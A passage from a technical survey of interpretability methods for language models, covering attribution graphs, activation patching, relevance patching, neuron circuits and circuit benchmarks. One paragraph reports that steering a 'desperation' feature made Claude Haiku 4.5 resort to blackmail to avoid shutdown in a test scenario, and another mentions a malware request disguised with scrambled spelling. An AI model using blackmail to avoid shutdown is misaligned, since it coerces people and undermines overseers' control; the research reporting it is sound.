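Suppose the output "Austin" has an edge of weight 6 from "Texas" and a direct edge of weight 2 from "Dallas". Dividing each by their total of 8 gives 0.75 and 0.25. "Dallas" also accounts for half of the total absolute weight of the edges into "Texas", so its influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The influence of "Texas" is 0.75, that of "state" is about 0.19, that of "country" is about 0.13, and that of the errors is about 0.06.

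Pruning keeps nodes from the top of this ranking as long as their combined influence is at most 80% of the total. Here "Texas" and "Dallas" together have 1.375 of the total 1.75, or 79%, so it keeps only these two. Pruning then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges up to 98% of the total score. On real prompts, this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the method weights them by their probabilities.

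Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They measure what pruning loses with a completeness score, the proportion of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes, which made the graph much easier to read but lowered completeness to 0.70.

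The same matrix can rank features for a hidden concept. The row of $B$ for "Austin" contains each node's influence on the output, and the row for "Texas" contains each node's influence on that feature. No further backward pass is needed once the edges are known.

Arithmetic provides the clearest example of a concept broken into its parts. On the prompt "36+59=", features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. A parallel route estimates the size of the sum, and the two routes meet in features for sums ending in 95. Ameisen and colleagues could check these labels by recording each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they had only example texts, they thought the feature for the digits 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5.

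### How influence differs from a relevance share

Influence and relevance shares are both calculated by multiplying proportions along each route and adding up the routes, as in the framework of Xiong and colleagues. The main difference is that influence uses absolute values. "Country" has a relevance share of −25% in "Texas", but its influence is positive, so a strong suppressor can rank near the top. This helps when deciding what to keep in a graph, because suppressors matter too, but a researcher who wants to know what activated a concept needs the signed edges.

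Absolute values also prevent cancellation, so a feature with large but opposite effects through two routes can still rank highly.

The drawback is that every proportion is now non-negative. Sixt and colleagues found that, under this condition, repeated averaging makes the rankings for different concepts alike. Short routes should limit this effect. On an analogy about capital cities, the average route from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

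However, part of that shortening is artificial. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path through seven layers of features for Copenhagen, while a cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1. It also omitted a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model uses that chain, the shorter graph is wrong about how "Denmark" became active.

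Another difference is that tracing in these graphs stops at error nodes, which have no incoming edges, while LRP continues through the original MLP to the components below it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

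### Weights averaged over a dataset

A feature that ranks highly on one prompt may do something different on others. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* built a graph for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should continue with a number above 11, and earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, as expected. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, the feature did not clearly depend on it and could favour 62 even after 1790. Someone who tested only the original prompt could easily have mistaken it for a feature that compares two years.

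Transcoders offer a way to look beyond one prompt because part of each edge is the same everywhere. If the source and target are on the same token and attention plays no role, their connection is the virtual weight

$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_l \mathbf{d}_s^{(l)}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{e}_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers that the source adds to before the target's layer. Ranking sources by virtual weight works poorly, however. Millions of features share one residual stream, so large weights often connect features that are never active together and can't affect each other in practice. For a feature that promotes the names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections had no clear link to games.

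They correct for this with statistics from a large body of text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's activation over all tokens, but counts only those where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) also gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st}=V_{st}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big],\qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

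Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. The extra weighting helps because weak activations are often polysemantic.

For example, suppose the target has activations 1, 3, 0 and 0 on four tokens. One source has a virtual weight of 1 and activations 2, 4, 0 and 0. A second source has a virtual weight of 5 and activations 0, 0, 4 and 4. The second source has the larger raw weight, but it is never active on the same token as the target, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. The first source has an ERA of (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5 and a TWERA of (1 × 2 + 3 × 4)/(1 + 3) = 3.5. If we added four tokens on which the target is inactive, the first source's ERA would halve and its TWERA would stay the same.

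When a researcher ranks the targets of one source, dividing by each target's average activation keeps targets from ranking higher just because they are often active. The division doesn't affect a ranking of the sources for one target, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

With TWERA, many more of the top connections of the game-name feature made sense. But the score relies heavily on which features occur together, so some connections with tiny virtual weights rank highly. It also misses suppression, because a source that reliably switches the target off is never active with it and scores zero. The score leaves out connections through attention.

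### Activation patching

Attribution graphs and LRP both start from what happened on one input. Activation patching tests what would happen if a component had a different activation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the component's activation, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the component with the saved value. If the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", a suitable output metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of component $n$ is

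$$c(n)=m\big(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-m(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt to explain, $x'$ is the other prompt, and the arrow marks the overwritten activation.

The direction of the swap affects which components activation patching finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from a prompt where the model shows a behaviour into one where it doesn't can find components that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction finds components that are necessary for it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the results can also change with the metric and with how the researcher alters the prompt. Patching measures real effects, but it doesn't produce one ranking that is correct for every purpose.

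Activation patching is slow because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates every component's effect at once by multiplying the change in each component's activation by the gradient of the metric. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Edges in sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the same idea to connections between sparse-autoencoder features. Their graphs cover the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and include the autoencoders' errors as nodes. An edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ has the score

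$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}}).$$

The last two factors estimate how much $d$ would change if $u$ took its value from the other prompt. Multiplying by $\partial m/\partial d$ converts this change into an effect on the output. Without that factor, the scores would rank contributions to the difference in $d$ between the prompts. CRP's score for a single unit under the basic rule is the same product, but with the feature's full activation instead of its difference between the prompts.

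Edges between neighbouring points in the residual stream need a correction. Part of the effect of $u$ on $d$ may pass through an attention or MLP feature in between, which has edges of its own. Marks and colleagues subtract that part from the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}-\sum_k\frac{\partial d}{\partial k}\frac{\partial k}{\partial u},$$

where $k$ runs over the features in between. If the total derivative is 5, and a feature in between has derivatives of 2 and 1.5, the direct part is 5 − 3 = 2. Without the subtraction, the graph would count those 3 units twice.

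Error nodes can have incoming edges here, unlike in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, so a researcher can see what contributed to an error even without knowing what the error means.

Marks and colleagues tested the graphs on subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They set everything outside a circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained, which is called faithfulness. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

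The features have an advantage in this comparison because an error node holds a list of numbers, while a neuron holds only one. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream also severely disrupted the model. The researchers cut one circuit to 86 nodes so they could label it by hand, but the smaller circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. It still showed a sensible procedure for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause and help carry the subject's number past it, and the last group promotes the matching verb.

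### Relevance Patching

Gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change in activation. Relevance Patching (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the structure of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an LRP backward pass:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\rho_n(x).$$

The coefficient $\rho_n$ is the component's relevance per unit of activation, so multiplying it by $n(x)$ would give ordinary LRP relevance. The number of passes is the same as for attribution patching.

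They tested it on sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", which the model should complete with the name of the person who receives the object. They used 100 pairs, each with one such prompt and a version with the two people swapped, and the metric was the difference between the scores of the two names. For eight models, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the results of real activation patching, where a correlation of one would mean perfect agreement up to scale.

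| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
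| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

On GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs, the gradient estimates were essentially unrelated to the true effects, while RelP's estimates nearly matched those effects. RelP's gains over gradients were usually smaller for attention outputs, where gradients already worked well in most models. On GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, gradients did slightly better than RelP (0.979 against 0.962). The RelP framework includes the rule that holds attention weights constant, but the researchers left it out of these experiments.

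This is strong evidence that LRP coefficients can track causal effects, but it has some limits. Agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The task is short and follows a template. The researchers also summed the scores over all dimensions of each output, so the test compares whole blocks rather than individual features.

RelP as tested ranks components for an output metric. To rank them for a hidden feature, we can start the backward pass at that feature's activation instead. In the worked example, P weights A, B and C by 2, 1 and −0.25, and their activations are 2, 1 and 4. Suppose that another input gives activations of 2, 3 and 0. The scores for P are then

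$$(2-2)\cdot 2=0,\qquad (3-1)\cdot 1=2,\qquad (0-4)\cdot(-0.25)=1.$$

The scores add up to 3, which is how much P rises, from 4 to 7. B now ranks first and A last, although A contributes the most to P on the original input. This is because comparing two inputs shows only what makes the concept differ between them, not what they have in common. To rank what the concept consists of on one input, we should set the baseline to zero, which turns the score back into conditional relevance (with the opposite sign if we keep the order of subtraction above).

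The later study *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calculates the coefficients on the altered prompt instead of the original, because it estimates the effect of restoring the original activations.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues apply these coefficients to single neurons, including the connections between them. Their score for source neuron $s$ and target neuron $t$ is

$$R_{s\to t}=v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s},$$

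where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the activations, and the derivative follows the LRP rules for transformers. This is conditional relevance with the target's own activation as the seed. They then divide by $v_t$ and multiply by the target's relevance for the output. The result, which they call attribution flow, is the same product of share and relevance that CRP uses for a single unit.

"Computing Conditional Feature Relevance in Neural Network Explanations" tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject–verb task of Marks and colleagues. For each of four sentence types, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder features needed about as many nodes.

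Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than Arora and colleagues, who attribute the difference to two choices. An MLP computes the activations of its hidden units, then mixes them into an output for the residual stream. Marks and colleagues counted each dimension of this output as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues used the hidden units, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also switched from integrated gradients to RelP, which closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. The definition of a neuron seems to matter more, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP on Pythia-70M with the earlier setup and still needed about 1,500 neurons for half of the performance.

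To test the edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest edges. Scores for direct contributions worked better than scores that included routes through other neurons. With direct scores, keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of over 80%. That many edges is far too many for a person to read, even with only 1,000 neurons.

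Their other main test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to identify the state and then its capital. For Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin", the same groups that Anthropic had used transcoders to find in another model. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

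One neuron associated with naming a capital had a consistent effect across the questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The effects are convincing, but the six-part circuit leaves out more than 200 of the neurons that the ranking selected.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders produce much better graphs than neurons do. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison discarded neurons with low activation instead of running the same gradient-based tracing on all neurons. The objection has some merit because activation doesn't reliably indicate relevance. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and extra training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

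### Ranking the concepts that use a feature

Researchers can also follow the connections upward, from a feature to the later features it contributes to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a preliminary test of whether this helps predict the effect of steering (changing a feature's activation to alter the model's behaviour).

The test began with two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. Both are active when a user asks for the colour of grass, but only one changes the answer to "Red" when suppressed. Their TWERA-ranked connections explain why. The feature with no effect mostly feeds features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software, while the other feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers then asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing the feature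 that had no effect on the grass question changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

They repeated the exercise with 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of zero means it always put the one with the steering effect first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

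| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but even with all the information, the predictions were only moderately better than chance. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting.

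The same approach picked out one of several features related to desperation. Its connections suggested acting on desperation, whereas the others led to features for discussing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to use blackmail in a test scenario where it could do so to avoid being shut down. Amplifying this feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others did not.

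## Do the rankings predict what happens when components are removed?

Relevance scores are computed on the unmodified network, so they may not predict the effect of removing a component when the removal switches other units on or off.

### Contributions and effects

In the worked example, A, B and C contribute 1, 1 and 4 to concept Q. Suppose Q also has a bias of −5, so its activation is ReLU(6 − 5) = 1. The bias doesn't change the gradient, so with Q's activation as the seed, gradient times activation still gives scores of 1, 1 and 4. But removing any one of the three features switches Q off, because its activation would be ReLU(5 − 5) = 0 without A or without B, and ReLU(2 − 5) = 0 without C.

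| Feature | Score for Q | Drop in Q if the feature shrinks by 10% | Drop in Q if the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The scores correctly predict the effects of small changes, but removal is a large change that takes Q below its threshold. Although C supplied most of Q's input, Q needed all three features to be active.

A feature can also score zero and still have an effect when removed. If P had a bias of −4.5, its pre-activation would be 4 + 1 − 1 − 4.5 = −0.5, so P would be off and every feature would score zero for it. But removing C, which suppresses P, would raise P to 0.5.

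In a deep network, every layer above the component can add errors of this kind. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with the true effects of replacing activations in language models. Most of the error came from nonlinearities in the rest of the network, not from the component's own activation function. To correct for it, they add a second-order term. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the effect is approximately

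$$\Delta\approx\mathbf{g}\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The gradient estimate is unreliable if the second term is large relative to the first. A researcher can calculate this ratio for every component and correct only the unreliable estimates. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each step reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

The check assumes that the network responds smoothly, so it would fail on Q. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so all three of Q's scores would look reliable. Sparse-autoencoder features often have a ReLU or a similar cut-off, a case Zhang and Wang leave to future work.

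### Redundancy and compensation

Removing an important component can also make it look useless. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Judea Pearl's firing squad analogy. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would kill him, stopping one soldier doesn't save him, so each soldier seems innocent when we test them separately.

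Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in attention layers. Suppose that a token attends equally to two positions that both hold the value 1, and ignores a third that holds 0. If we suppress the attention score of one position, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we suppress both. They found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The gradient for each attention score is also close to zero, because raising one position's weight lowers the other's. LRP that treats attention weights as constants would give each position half of the output's relevance, which fairly describes what each one supplied.

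Later layers can compensate as well. The best-known example is GPT-2 Small's completion of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

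Removing components separately can even make the backups look more important than the name movers. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they held components in later layers at their original values to prevent compensation, the effect was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

A relevance score avoids this reversal because nothing compensates in an unchanged run. However, it can't identify an inactive backup that would take over if another component were removed. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and individual removal effect, so no score based only on these quantities, including gradient times activation, can distinguish them. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to disable the behaviour,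 but not to someone who wants to know how the model produced an answer, since the backup played no part in it.

### Removing the feature, the concept and both

To test a conditional score, we need to isolate the part of a feature's effect that depends on the concept. Removing the lower feature alone isn't enough, because it may also affect the output by other routes. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare four outputs. For lower feature $i$ and concept $c$, the joint effect is

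$$J(i,c)=f-f_{\setminus i}-f_{\setminus c}+f_{\setminus ic}.$$

Here $f$ is the original output, $f_{\setminus i}$ is the output without the lower feature, $f_{\setminus c}$ is the output without the concept, and $f_{\setminus ic}$ is the output without either.

The difference $f-f_{\setminus i}$ is what the output loses, by any route, when the feature is removed. The difference $f-f_{\setminus c}$ is what it loses when the concept is removed, including what other features supplied. The sum of these two losses double-counts the part that runs from the feature through the concept, while the loss from removing both, $f-f_{\setminus ic}$, counts it once. Subtracting this third loss from the sum leaves the shared part and gives the formula above. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle, which also gives the size of the overlap of two sets as the sum of their sizes minus the size of their union.

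In the worked example, the output is 3P + Q. The next table applies the formula to feature C and concept Q, first without a bias and then with the bias of −5.

| Removed | Output, no bias | Output, bias of −5 in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 13 |
| C | 17 | 15 |
| Q | 12 | 12 |
| C and Q | 15 | 15 |
| Joint effect | 18 − 17 − 12 + 15 = 4 | 13 − 15 − 12 + 15 = 1 |
| C's score through Q | 4 | 4 |

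Without the bias, removing C lowers the output by only 1, but the joint effect of C and Q is 4, the amount that passes through Q. CRP also gives 4. With the bias, the joint effect falls to 1, while gradient times activation still gives 4. A and B also have joint effects of 1 with Q, which confirms the three-way tie.

We can also read the formula as the feature's effect while the concept is present, minus its effect once the concept is gone:

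$$J(i,c)=(f-f_{\setminus i})-(f_{\setminus c}-f_{\setminus ic}).$$

For two interchangeable components, the joint effect is negative. If the output stays at 1 until both are removed, the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Gong and colleagues use a similar comparison to search for backups, ranking heads by how much their removal effect grows after the name movers are removed. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking from the unchanged model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of 0.40, so the result depended on removing the name movers.

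A feature and a concept can have a joint effect on the output even if nothing passes from the feature to the concept. Suppose a feature is the only input to P and has no connection to concept Q, P and Q are both 2, and the output is ReLU(P + Q − 2) = 2. Removing the feature, Q or both reduces the output to zero, so the joint effect is 2, but the feature and Q interact only in the layer above them. To rank what Q consists of, it is therefore better to remove the lower feature and record the change in Q's activation. This matches a backward pass that starts from Q.

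### Tests of joint relevance

Xiong and colleagues measured how well NRM's joint relevance correlates with the joint effect. Their first network classified MNIST's handwritten digits with 97.71% accuracy. They used the basic LRP rule to score pairs with one unit from each of the network's two hidden layers, and triples that also included an input pixel. The formula for a triple's joint effect combines eight network outputs, one for each choice of which members to remove. It adds the outputs with an even number of removals and subtracts the others.

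They also tested VGG-16 on 100 random ImageNet photographs. Here they scored pairs of channels and pairs of clusters, where each cluster contains positions with similar activations.

| Method | MNIST pairs | MNIST triples | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Summed LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | under 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
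| Summed activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | under 0.001 | 0.162 |

For pairs in the small network, joint relevance accounts for about 90% of the variance in the joint effects (0.947 squared). For channels in VGG-16, this falls to about 28%. VGG-16's greater depth may partly explain the drop, and so may the propagation rule. The researchers used the positive-only rule in its convolutional layers, so the scores couldn't show when a lower channel suppressed a higher one.

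The other three methods weren't designed to score interactions, which makes the large gaps between the methods less impressive. Summed LRP adds up the units' separate relevances, and occlusion measures how much the output falls when both units are removed. Either can give a high score to two important units that don't interact. Xiong and colleagues chose these baselines because they knew of no existing method for scoring interactions in arbitrary sets of neurons. The comparison shows that predicting a joint effect requires a joint score, but not that LRP is the best way to calculate one. Comparing against conductance or an ordinary gradient, restricted to the same pairs, would be a harder test. Even against these baselines, the lead for clusters was small, at 0.399 compared with 0.344 for occlusion.

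The correlations also pool pairs with different upper units. Joint relevance depends partly on the upper unit's own relevance, so a method could do well by finding the important upper units, even if it ordered the units below each of them badly. Calculating the correlation separately for each concept would test a conditional ranking more directly.

### Choosing the replacement value

The ranking can depend on the value that replaces a component's activation. Without its bias, Q falls by 4 when C is set from 4 to zero, and by 1 when A is set from 2 to zero, so C ranks first. If C's average activation over many inputs is 3.5 and A's is zero, replacing each with its average lowers Q by 0.5 for C and by 1 for A, so A ranks first. As with Relevance Patching, replacing activations with zero measures what each component contributes to Q, while replacing them with their averages measures what each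 contributes to making Q unusual on this input.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer to replace a component's activation with one from another input rather than with any fixed value, because the component can actually produce it. The resulting combination of activations may still be unrealistic. If one channel's activation comes from a photograph of a beach and all the others from a photograph of a kitchen, the network is in a state it probably never encountered in training. The measured effect then partly reflects how the network handles strange combinations, and this problem grows when researchers replace hundreds of components at once. Repeating the test with several replacement values would at least show which parts of the ranking are stable.

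The other input also determines what the test measures. If we replace a name in the prompt with a random one, we test how the model prefers the right name to the random one, which is a narrower task than producing the right name.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It ranks attention heads using activation patching in each direction. The two rankings would be the same if a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model. In GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

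Rankings are therefore easier to confirm when the two prompts are very similar. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that Relevance Patching agreed closely with activation patching, but they used prompts with swapped names, so the agreement might be weaker for prompts that differ more.

### Benchmarks for ranking components

The main benchmarks rank components by their importance to a language model's output, so they test conditional rankings only indirectly. The most widely used is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It covers four language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions.

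For each ranking, MIB keeps the top 0.1% of components and replaces the activations of the rest with values from another prompt. It repeats this for larger shares, up to the whole model. Each time, it measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means the same preference as the full model. It then summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

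- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

The best method overall in the first results was a version of attribution patching that scores connections and averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. Edin and colleagues then improved on it with GIM, which uses LRP's rules for normalisation and multiplication in transformers. GIM also changes the softmax gradient to reveal redundant attention. The averages below are for MIB's public test set.

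| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| GIM | 2.13 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 1.56 |
| Attribution patching, single gradient | 0.93 |
| Random ranking | 0.27 |

On CMD, GIM was about equal to attribution patching with averaged gradients. The rules from LRP seem to matter a lot. In a separate test that ranked input tokens for Gemma 2 2B on yes/no questions, GIM scored 0.59. Its score fell to 0.09 without the multiplication rule, 0.37 without the normalisation rule, and 0.53 without the new softmax rule.

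*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition on MIB's private test set. Combining the scores of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with averaged gradients. Another entry discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was 0.08 or lower in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but 0.45 in the ninth.

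Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking that preserves the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes, currently has the highest CPR score. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. However, a value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. This can happen when a ranking keeps the components that support the answer and drops those that oppose it.

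Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem with CPR and also point out that large circuits dominate the area under the curve. Even a random ranking therefore gets about 0.25, just because the circuit eventually includes the whole model.

The result is very different on CMD, which penalises overshooting. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of components do the most damage when removed together. Its average CMD over 12 combinations of model and task was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution.

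They also compared rankings of attention heads on three measures that give more weight to small circuits. The first is the damage from removing the top heads, the second is how well those heads preserve the behaviour by themselves, and the third subtracts the damage that removing them does to other tasks. Scores are averaged over three models and five tasks, and higher is better.

| Method | Damage from removal | Behaviour preserved | Damage specific to the task |
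|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching, single gradient | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Despite the problem of backup heads, replacing heads one at a time did almost as well as JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner's main advantage on the largest model was speed, as it took about 15 minutes and individual replacement took 97. Individual replacement did worse when the researchers sorted heads by absolute effect instead of signed effect, with scores of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. Separating supporting heads from opposing ones evidently helps when removing or preserving a behaviour.

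Exact tests of single components don't always do so well. MIB includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit. Replacing connections one at a time identified the circuit's connections with a score of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings, while the best gradient method reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues caution that they used fewer examples for the slower exact test, but also note that the effects of replacing connections separately may not predict the effect of changing many together.
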